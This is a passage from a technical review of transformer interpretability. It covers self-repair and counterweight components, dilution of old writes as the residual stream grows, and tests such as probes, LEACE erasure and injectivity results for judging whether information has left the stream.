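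They then varied the dose on the core and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. A direction is the output weight of a neuron, or a similar vector from an attention head or MLP layer. At each dose, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. The core had the same dose with and without this replacement, so its contribution cancelled out.

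Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights, with a negative slope, and the other 16 were "relays", which contribute more as the signal grows. Among the remaining 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

The line for one neuron in Mistral's last layer, on true statements, is about −0.40 − 0.40λ:

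| Dose λ | Contribution to the correct verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 |
| 0 (no signal from the core) | −0.40 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | 0 |

Setting λ to 0 removes the core's signal and raises this neuron's contribution by 0.40. That rise would count as repair in an ablation study, although the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict, just half as strongly.

The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. A slightly curved line did better, so the responses are smooth but not exactly straight. They usually level off at doses beyond −1.

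The counterweights were also present in the base models, so instruction tuning did not create them.

These results cover one task and one answer position. The researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the sample is not representative, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. The linear relationship applies only to doses between −1 and 1, the core's natural values on the two statements.

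### Backup heads respond before they are needed

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on GPT-2 Small and the Mary and John task. They varied the signal from two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and measured ten heads in the two layers above. Seven responded roughly linearly, with reliable slopes that were all negative. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

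Five of the seven were backup name movers. They seemed to contribute more as soon as the signal weakened, instead of staying flat near λ = 1, so the model may already use the same relationship when nothing is broken.

Of the other three heads, two barely responded and L11H10 had a curved response. L11H10 gets much of its information about the name movers through L10H7, which also changes with the dose. Setting L10H7 to its value on the partner prompt together with the name movers made L11H10's response almost straight and nearly quadrupled its slope.

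The evidence for individual backup heads is weaker than for L10H7. When the researchers left the intact dose out of the fit, two of the ten heads lost their reliable slopes, and one head that the name movers cannot affect, because it is in an earlier layer, gained one. The intact dose matters most for deciding whether a response already exists before an ablation, so a result that depends on it needs more data at nearby doses.

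A component can also have a negative slope while supporting the answer. In the Mistral model, a direction in one attention head contributes about 0.22 to the correct verdict at λ = 1 and 0.30 at λ = 0. It supports the verdict in both cases, but less when the core already supports it. Backup heads may work this way too, since McDougall and colleagues found no large negative contributions from them in the intact model. Components that reduce their support and components that oppose the upstream signal both count as counterweights, but only the latter can be deleting that signal.

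### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, while Rushing and Nanda estimated around 30% in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable because Rushing and Nanda included the rescaling of the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues looked at one later component's contribution.

When S/S' is 1.02, rescaling raises a logit of 15 by 0.30. A component that contributed −0.5 to that logit now contributes −0.51, a change of only 0.01 and in the wrong direction for repair. Rescaling also cannot explain why several counterweights switched from negative to positive contributions at strong doses, because it cannot change a contribution's sign.

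The interventions also differed. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with its value on the partner statement or a more extreme one, which is less likely to shorten the residual stream vector than deleting a write. They made this check in three models, with 50 pairs of statements each, and caution that it does not carry over to deletions. Anyone who ablates a component to look for self-repair should therefore still freeze the final normalisation.

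### Separating standing deletion from recruitment

Three measurements help to tell these processes apart: the later component's contribution in the intact model, its response to small changes in the signal, and whether the repair remains when the final normalisation is frozen.

| Process | Contribution in the intact model | Response to a small loss of signal | Repair with normalisation frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
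| Standing deletion or suppression | Opposes the signal | Opposes it proportionally less | Remains |
| Standing backup | Zero or supportive | Supports the answer proportionally more | Remains |
| Recruited compensation | Unaffected by the signal near its normal strength | None until enough of the signal is gone | Remains |
| Normalisation | None of its own | Depends on the stream's length | Disappears |

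The response to small doses distinguishes recruited compensation from standing opposition and standing backup. A component's contribution in the intact model helps to distinguish the latter two. To count as standing opposition, the component must oppose the answer more as the upstream signal grows, since a negative contribution alone may have a cause unrelated to that signal.

The smallest reduction that Ahmad and colleagues tested was from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5, a quarter of the way to the opposite signal. A component that switched on after a much smaller loss could still look like a standing counterweight. Testing λ values of 0.9 and 1.1 would help distinguish the two. At 1.1, the signal is slightly stronger than normal, so a counterweight that deletes it should subtract more, whereas a component that only responds to damage should not change. The self-repressing head in GPT-2 Medium passed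 a rough version of this test, since it contributed less as the researchers added more of its own output to its input.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that most reported self-repair is the release of an existing opposition, but they do not rule out recruited compensation in other settings. A component that is inactive in the intact model and switches on after an ablation would be an exception.

### How self-repair hides deletion

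Self-repair can also make a real deletion hard to detect. Ablating the early write changes the output little because a later component was already removing it, so the write may seem unimportant. If the experimenter instead ablates the component that removes the write, other components may take over the removal. L11H10 partly takes over from L10H7 in this way. In GELU-4L, later components removed some of L0H2's output when the six heads that normally delete it could not read it.

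Normalisation can also hide a deletion. Suppose a component lowers a logit of 15 by 0.4, partly by removing an earlier write. Ablating the component leaves that write in place, which makes the stream longer, and S/S' falls to 0.98. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, the logit changes by −0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.09, so the measured effect is less than a quarter of the component's actual 0.4. Measuring how much of the early write remains at each layer, as a projection ratio on the raw stream, avoids this problem because the ratio does not depend on the final normalisation.

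### Why a counterweight need not free memory

A negative slope does not show that a component removes the upstream write. Suppose the difference between the output vectors for "true" and "false" is (1, 1). A core neuron writes (2, 0), which adds 2 to the margin. A counterweight reads the first axis and writes (0, −1.4), which removes 70% of that effect. The stream then holds (2, −1.4), which still contains everything the core wrote. If the core's write is half as large, the counterweight subtracts half as much, so its slope is negative. But its projection ratio on the core's write is 0, and it has taken up a second direction without freeing the first.

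Some counterweights in the true/false task may remove part of what the core writes, since both affect words related to truth. Their input weights also tend to align with what the core writes, and closer alignment goes with a steeper slope (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). This supports the idea that they read the core's output directly, but it does not show that they subtract it.

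The location of the strongest counterweights also makes memory management an unlikely explanation for them. In Qwen and Mistral they are in the last layer, and in Gemma only three layers follow. Llama's strongest is better placed, with eight layers after it, but its slope is only −0.03, compared with −1.16 for Qwen's. As with copy suppression, a counterweight near the end of the model may instead help by preventing overconfidence.

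The dose experiment could also test for deletion if, at each dose, the experimenter recorded the counterweight's write along the core's output vector as well as its effect on the verdict. If the counterweight subtracted more of that vector as the dose rose, it would be deleting at least part of the core's write. It would take a separate test to show whether the model benefited from the freed room.

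## Dilution by a growing stream

An old write can lose influence even if no component subtracts it, because later writes increase the stream's norm. In some models this growth is so regular that it might partly substitute for deletion.

### How fast the stream grows

Measurements from 2023 show that the norm of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions, grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, an almost fivefold increase. The norm also grows steadily in OPT models, but it shrinks in the later layers of some GPT-Neo and Pythia models.

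Suppose a write has length 5, the stream has length 100, and the stream grows by 5% per layer. The write starts at 5% of the stream's length. After 30 layers, the stream's length is 100 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ 432, and the write is 1.2% of it. A component that reads the write from the normalised stream at that point gets less than a quarter of the reading it would have got at the start.

Some growth follows from adding vectors at all. For a stream x and a write w,

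‖x + w‖² = ‖x‖² + 2(x · w) + ‖w‖²

A write perpendicular to the stream lengthens it. If the stream has length 10 and the write has length 1, the cosine of the angle between them must be −0.05 to keep the stream's length constant. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that successive writes in a high-dimensional space are unlikely to oppose the stream this consistently by chance. In their experiments, ordinary streams became up to 120 times as long as those in a design that handles length separately.

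However, if writes are perpendicular and equal in size, the stream's length grows more and more slowly. After L writes of length 1, its length is √L, so its variance grows in proportion to depth. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes this linear growth in variance in transformers at initialisation. The stream's length can grow by a constant percentage with each write only if later writes are larger than earlier ones.

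### Why later writes are larger

Later layers could write more because their weights are larger, or because some property of the stream that survives normalisation, such as the number of active features, increases with depth. In GPT-2 XL, the evidence favours the first explanation. The OV matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention layers' outputs. Later MLPs also write more when all MLPs receive random vectors of the same size, and between layers 30 and 43 their outputs grow at the same rate as on real text.

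Random vectors activate about four times as many MLP neurons as real streams do, so they are an imperfect substitute. The MLP weight matrices do not grow at the expected rate. Part of the growth seems to come from a rising share of active neurons, which also occurs with random inputs.

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so weights that stay large may be useful to the model. But training often exempts gains, the learned scale factors in the normalisation, from this penalty. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) proposes that these gains produce most of the growth in outputs. If so, late writes can grow large with little penalty, and their size is weak evidence that dilution is useful.

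The same work gives a reason for growth unrelated to clearing old information. If L earlier layers have each written an independent vector of length 1, a new layer has to write a vector of length about √L to change their sum substantially.

### Cancelling a vector of unknown scale

Dilution might replace deletion because exact cancellation is difficult. A component reads the stream only after normalisation has divided it by its root mean square, S. A vector v in the stream therefore reaches the component as v/S. To write −v, the component has to multiply by −S, but it doesn't receive S. If its weights assume a fixed scale Ŝ instead, it writes −(Ŝ/S)v and leaves

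(1 − Ŝ/S)v

Take a component whose weights assume a scale of 10, and a value of 3 on the first axis:

| Actual scale | Error in the assumed scale | Reading | Write | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.30 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 20% too low | 0.24 | −2.4 | 0.6 |
| 8.33 | 20% too high | 0.36 | −3.6 | −0.6 |

Figliolia and Millidge describe the same obstacle for writes in general. Normalisation removes the length of each token's stream from a layer's input, so the layer can match that length only on average and will write too much at some tokens and too little at others. This could be part of why the six heads in GELU-4L delete unevenly.

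But imprecise deletion can still be worthwhile. With an error of 20%, it removes 96% of the variance that the vector adds to other readings, as in the earlier noise estimate. Dilution at GPT-2 XL's growth rate would need about 37 layers to reduce a write's share to a fifth. Cancelling reduces the leftover as long as the assumed scale is less than twice the actual one. The unknown scale would make deletion approximate, but it doesn't explain why a model would avoid deletion.

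One could test how much the unknown scale matters by removing normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model with only a small increase in loss (0.03 for GPT-2 XL). Components in the resulting models read the raw stream, so they could cancel a vector exactly. If, after further training, they deleted more than components in an ordinary GPT-2, the unknown scale probably limits deletion in the ordinary model.

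Some models' streams shrink, which also shows that growth is not inevitable. A stream can only become shorter if some writes oppose it, so these models must be able to cancel at least part of what their streams hold. They may have learned to predict the stream's scale. Shrinking alone doesn't prove deletion, because scaling the whole stream down evenly removes no information.

The first token's stream fits the idea that a predictable scale makes cancelling easier. In GPT-2 XL, its norm grows very large in the early layers, levels off and then shrinks after about layer 35. The first position cannot attend to any others, so when every text begins with the same marker, its stream is the same in every text. Later layers could learn its exact scale, but they could also learn the exact vector and subtract it without reading it, which would lose no information about the text.

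### Whether a diluted write is lost

A component can compensate for dilution with larger weights. In the example with 5% growth, weights 4.3 times as large would restore the original reading after 30 layers. They would also amplify any interference along the same direction, so whether the write remains readable depends on that interference rather than on the stream's length.

If the rest of the stream points in a random direction, its typical extent along any one axis is its length divided by √1,600, or 40, in GPT-2 XL. The write of length 5 can then end up in very different situations:

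| | Stream length | Typical interference | Write divided by interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 layers later, after writes in random directions | 432 | 10.8 | 0.46 |
| 30 layers later, after writes that avoid its direction | 432 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The stream is equally long in the last two cases, but only the random writes make the old value hard to read. Measuring the stream's length alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

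The growth rate may also overstate dilution. If every write were perpendicular to the stream, it would have to be about 30% as long as the stream to make the stream 4.5% longer. The writes in GPT-2 XL appeared too short for this, so they probably point partly along the stream. A write in exactly the stream's direction dilutes nothing, because it also makes every old value 4.5% larger.

Dilution weakens all existing values, including those that later layers still need. In the example, a value would keep its original share only if further writes in its direction made it 4.3 times as large. Neurons that strengthen what they read could supply these writes. Gerstner and Schütze found that such neurons are much more common than neurons that weaken what they read, but did not establish whether they selectively preserve values for later use.

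The projection ratio could help answer this. It would rise with the stream's length for a value that components keep amplifying, and stay near 1 for a value they do not amplify. Readers' gains might also partly compensate for the dilution. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that these gains vary in size and direction from layer to layer in standard language models, so layers at different depths can emphasise different coordinates of the same stream.

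### Late layers that barely turn the stream

Old writes fade only if new writes grow in proportion to the stream. Csordás and colleagues found that this happens only in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. The size of a layer's write relative to the stream is fairly steady there, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. New writes are therefore too small to dilute the old ones much through most of the second half.

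*Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "PreNorm dilution" for the way a growing stream weakens each layer's contribution. A late layer's write may therefore have little effect even when it adds something new. Figliolia and Millidge attribute this problem partly to weight decay, which discourages the large weights that late layers would need.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) measures how much the stream's direction changes. It defines the distance between two states as the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so the distance is 0 for states with the same direction and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers had a distance below 0.2 from the preceding layer. In LLaMA2-13B, the distance approached zero across the last third of the model.

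The figure for Qwen3-8B is less striking than it seems, because a distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees, and a perpendicular write must be 73% as long as the stream to turn it that far. The LLaMA2-13B result is more informative. If the direction hardly changes, neither does the normalised stream, so old writes barely fade across those layers.

Sun and colleagues argue that growth in the stream's variance makes late layers ineffective. Their derivation shows only that the variance grows somewhere between linearly and exponentially with depth. They trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any single layer after the first barely affected performance, whereas in the other model the late layers mattered more. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that deeper pre-norm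 models had higher variance in their last layer and made less use of their layers.

To slow the growth, Sun and colleagues multiplied the normalised input to layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. This reduced the variance and lowered the training loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied the same scaling and found no discernible improvement on three measures of how its models used their depth. The lower loss may therefore have a cause other than better use of depth.

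### How far back later layers read

If dilution worked like deletion, later layers would depend only on recent writes. The GitHub user UFO-101 published code for a test on GPT-2 XL that limits each attention and MLP layer to the outputs of the k most recent layers. The code replaces older outputs with their averages at the same token position, which removes only the variation between texts. The test uses 100 texts from the Pile, each cut to at most 100 tokens.

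With very short horizons, the loss was close to 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. It fell most steeply between horizons of 10 and 25 layers, then approached 3.14. GPT-2 Small seemed too shallow to show a similar horizon.

The high loss at a horizon of 10 suggests that some layers depend on outputs from more than ten layers earlier, and that those outputs remain usable despite dilution. The recovery at longer horizons is harder to interpret, because a longer horizon also affects fewer layers. In a 48-layer model, a horizon of 10 cuts about 62% of the connections between pairs of layers, and a horizon of 24 cuts about 25%. The loss would therefore fall even if layers used old and recent outputs equally.

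Restricting only layers 20 and above, and testing horizons of up to 20, would keep the number of affected layers constant. Any remaining effect of distance would then be easier to attribute to the age of the writes, though this would not test the earlier layers.

In a related experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's output from a later layer's input and measured how much the later layer's write changed, without passing that change on to subsequent layers. Some layers strongly affected later layers that were not close to them. So at least some old writes remain useful many layers later in a newer model too.

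### How quickly the stream changes with depth

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measured how similar the residual stream is at different layers in 16 language models. For each of 10,000 passages, they averaged the stream over all tokens, then compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores overall scale and rotation.

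A stream can stay similar across layers even if each layer writes something completely new. If all writes are equally large and uncorrelated, the similarity between layers i and j, where i is the earlier, is

i / j

The similarity is then 0.5 between layers 10 and 20 and 0.75 between layers 30 and 40, although the layers in each pair are ten apart. Later states are more similar because each additional write is a smaller part of the sum.

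Gahtan and colleagues combine the similarities into an "effective depth". With ρ(k) for the average similarity between layers k apart in a model with L layers,

effective depth = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. The result is 1 if all layers have identical states and L if their states are unrelated. For equal, uncorrelated writes it is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. With two layers, for instance, ρ(1) is 0.5 and the effective depth is 2/1.5, or 1.33.

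Fifteen of the 16 models fell below this reference, so their streams changed even less with depth. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it when the researchers normalised each token's vector before averaging.

The same formula gives a prediction for dilution. If uncorrelated writes made a 32-layer stream grow by 4.5% per layer, the similarity would halve about every eight layers:

| 32-layer stream | Effective depth |
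|---|---|
| Uncorrelated writes with 4.5% growth per layer | 2.11 |
| Equal, uncorrelated writes | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.47 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.15 |

The real streams retain more of their earlier state than either calculation predicts. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the real streams and the prediction for equal, uncorrelated writes to correlations between the layers' writes. Some of these correlated writes might renew old values that would otherwise fade. The measure does not show which values they renew, and a single write could still disappear while the stream as a whole stays similar to its earlier state.

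Gahtan and colleagues stress that a layer can add something important while changing the total only slightly, so low effective depth does not mean that most layers are unused. Low effective depth also does not require a learned way of managing memory, since they found it both in nine trained models and in untrained versions of them with random weights. The pair that differed most was Qwen3.5-2B, with an effective depth of about 1.1 after training and 1.5 with random weights.

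## Testing whether information has left the stream

A single write can disappear from a stream that otherwise hardly changes, so researchers have to test each write separately to find out whether its information is gone. "Gone" can mean at least five things, listed here roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest:

| Claim | Usual test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The write is smaller | Projection ratio | A small remainder may still be easy to read |
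| A linear reader fails | Linear probe | The information may have taken a non-linear form |
| Every practical reader fails | Non-linear probes | A better probe might succeed |
| The model no longer uses the information | Erase it and measure the predictions | The erasure may damage other information, or the model may recover what it lost |
| The state does not contain the information | Look for different texts with identical states | Such texts may exist but be too rare to find |

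A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. In the toy models that tracked coins, for example, the old outcome did not affect the predictions but still shifted the average residual stream. Noise can also make a write unreadable without reducing its length.

### How much a remaining 12% can carry

In GELU-4L, later heads cut the median projection ratio of L0H2's output to 0.12. Suppose a write like this distinguishes two equally common kinds of text. Its reading averages 0 for one kind and 1 for the other, until a later component shrinks the gap to 0.12. Other writes add normally distributed noise along the same direction. A linear reader does best with a threshold halfway between the two averages:

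| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy with a gap of 1 | Accuracy with a gap of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 55% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% (about one error in a billion) |

After the cut, the two kinds of text overlap almost completely with the larger noise, but with the smaller noise the threshold is still six standard deviations from either average. The remaining length is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the information survived.

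The timing of the noise also matters. If the noise of 0.5 is already there when the later component multiplies everything along the direction by 0.12, the noise shrinks to 0.06 and the reader still gets 84% right. This shrinking loses information only if new noise is added afterwards.

### Separating the probe's work from the stream's

A probe tests directly whether a reader can tell the two kinds of text apart, but a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trains probes to predict it. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

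In tests on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones right. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents than the linear probe's.

Control tasks matter for deletion because researchers often look for it by comparing layers. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6% on part-of-speech tags and from 71.2% to 65.2% on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe with either task. The second layer may therefore represent grammar just as well, even though the probe's part-of-speech accuracy is slightly lower there.

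A high control score does not always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.5% of random tags right, although the researchers' other tests had suggested that it was selective. They question whether the probe alone produces this accuracy. Each word's tag is chosen at random, but the stream contains the word's identity, which determines the tag.

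The control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. The same control would suit L0H2, whose output may carry only position.

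### Information that only some readers can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a reader. They choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve on a property Y without seeing the state X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. The loss is the negative log-probability, as for a language model. The usable information is the improvement:

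I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random, and Y is whether they are equal. The average state is (0, 0) whether they are equal or not, so the state contains 0 bits of usable information about Y for a linear predictor, but a full bit for a predictor that multiplies the coordinates. Two gated neurons can compute this product exactly, and if they write it to a third axis, a linear probe in the next layer can decode Y.

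Processing a state cannot increase its mutual information with Y, but it can make the information already there usable. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. When a linear probe fails, the information may therefore only have changed form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about highly non-linear representations, which can contain a lot of information even when little of it is linearly usable.

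Researchers can also try non-linear probes, but even if every probe they try fails, a better one might still succeed. For testing whether a later layer can use the information, the most relevant probes are the functions that layer can compute.

### What LEACE guarantees

Researchers can guarantee that linear predictors will fail to recover a piece of information from the stream. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor beats a constant guess if every class has the same average state, and that some linear predictor does if the averages differ. The result holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

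If all classes have the same average state, a linear predictor does no better under a convex loss than if it gave the same output every time. The predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average state, and because the loss is convex, the average loss over the class is at least as high as the loss at that average output. Equal average states make that average output the same for every class, so always giving it would do at least as well.

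LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class averages equal while changing the states as little as possible in mean square. For a property with two classes or a single numerical value, the formula is

r(x) = x − σ (σᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (σᵀ Σ⁻¹ σ)

where μ is the average state, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, and σ is the covariance of each coordinate with the property.

Suppose a property z is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the state is (z + n, n), where n is noise with a variance of 1. LEACE subtracts the second coordinate from the first to find z, then removes z from the first coordinate, leaving (n, n). Setting the first coordinate to zero would also erase z, but it would leave (0, n), and the mean squared change would be twice as large because the noise in that coordinate would be removed too.

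The guarantee does not cover non-linear readers, even simple ones. In the example with two random coordinates, the class averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and a non-linear reader can still fully recover Y. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no one can reliably hide a property from every non-linear reader without destroying other information, because a state could in principle hold the property in encrypted form.

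*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes when their averages are equal. Suppose one class always reads 0, while the other reads 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both average 0, but a random member of the second class reads higher than a member of the first 75% of the time. Averages that are equal over all texts can also differ within a particular type of text. In the earlier example, the first coordinate alone reveals Y when the second coordinate is 1.

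### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it and measuring how much worse the model performed. They studied BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

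The results below are for erasure from BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. The words BERT had to predict were included in its input, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
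| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The last layer still contains information about where phrases start, but the model does not need it there to predict the word. It may have used the information earlier. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses a property, and the two were almost uncorrelated across the six properties tested.

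The fall to 7.1% for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the erasure left only 30 dimensions and removing random directions accounted for 82 of the 87 points lost.

Elazar and colleagues ran a second control that restored the erased property. They attached the correct label to each state as 32 extra numbers and trained the output layer to use them. Word accuracy rose to 97.3%, above its original level, when they restored part of speech. It reached only 73.8% when they restored grammatical relations, so erasing those relations had removed other information too. Because this control involved new training, a recovery in accuracy does not show that the original model used the property in the same way.

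The choice of eraser can also change where a property seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment, 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 dimensions and had the largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11.

They also erased part of speech from the input of every layer in several language models. They fitted a new eraser at each layer, because erasing a property early changes what later layers receive. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than such a predictor, so the erasure probably also pushed Pythia into states that do not occur in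 normal use.

### Why different prompts almost never share a state

In theory, a language model's state almost never loses information about the prompt completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost surely produce different states at their last token.

The proof assumes training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of gradient descent steps. It also requires every component to be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. GELU, softmax and the usual form of LayerNorm qualify, but ReLU does not, so the theorem does not cover the OPT models.

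For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and random weights have zero probability of making the states equal. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none, so training does not make the states equal either.

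The researchers also searched for collisions in trained models, comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model, and found no pair with the same state. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. This second search also found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B.

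Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt by trying different tokens at each position until the model reproduces the recorded state. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly. However, it needs the states at every position. The researchers left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. The final state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, which at 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits. Identifying one of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits. Some prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens must therefore share a final state, though a random search is very unlikely to find such a pair.

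Under the theorem, hardly any write can count as deleted in an absolute sense. Even if the six heads in GELU-4L had removed L0H2's write perfectly, someone with the model and the final state could in principle work out the prompt, run the model again and read the write. The model's later layers cannot do this, because they have fixed weights and process the state only once. Whether a write counts as deleted therefore has to depend on what those layers can still read.

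Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still present. But information that only an exhaustive search can recover may be useless to the next layer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a similarly practical standard, treating a model as invertible if someone can actually find a function that inverts it.

### Information that comes back

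A property can become readable again after an experimenter erases it. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found this in AION-1, a 12-block transformer that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They used LEACE to erase spatial extent, a measure of how widely a galaxy's light is spread, from the first block's output, then trained new probes at every later stage. As a control, they fitted a second eraser to shuffled labels.

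| Stage | R² of the probe, intact | After erasure | After control erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| After the attention layer in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| End of the model | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |

One attention layer made spatial extent almost as readable as it was before the erasure. The layer could not have copied the information from unerased tokens, because the researchers applied the eraser to every token. However, they had fitted the eraser to the average state over each galaxy's 585 tokens, so its guarantee covers only that average.

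Suppose a galaxy has two tokens, with values 1 and −1 if the galaxy is large and −1 and 1 if it is small. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove. An attention head that places 90% of its attention on the first token and 10% on the second gets 0.8 for a large galaxy and −0.8 for a small one. If the head writes this value to both tokens, a probe on the average state can recover the size again.

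Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know whether AION-1 recomputes the old representation or forms a different one. The recovery was incomplete. At the end of the model, a probe for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, had an R² of 0.865 after the erasure, compared with 0.918 in the intact model and 0.908 with the control eraser.

Elazar and colleagues had seen similar recoveries in BERT. When they erased part of speech in one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. After erasure in the second part of the network, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. This could mean that BERT needs several layers to rebuild the property, but the pattern reversed when the researchers masked the words.

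### Blocking attention to other positions

If an experimenter erases a fact at only one position, attention can copy it back from earlier positions. A probe that then finds the fact shows that the model could retrieve it, but not that the fact survived at the tested position.

The experimenter therefore has to repeat the test with that route blocked. Setting the attention to earlier positions to zero is a crude way to do this, because the head would then attend more to whatever remains. It is better to keep the attention weights from the normal run and remove the fact from what the heads copy. Comparing the two runs shows where the information came from:

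| Later probe with attention open | Later probe with attention blocked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The position still held the fact in a form that the eraser missed |
| Succeeds | Fails | Attention copied the fact back from other positions |
| Fails | Fails | The fact is no longer readable to this kind of probe |

The same applies when a model component, rather than an experimenter, removes the write. If the measured prediction is at a later position, the experimenter also has to block any copies that intermediate positions received before the removal.

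### Putting the write back

None of these tests shows whether the model benefits from removing a write. To find out, an experimenter can undo the removal:

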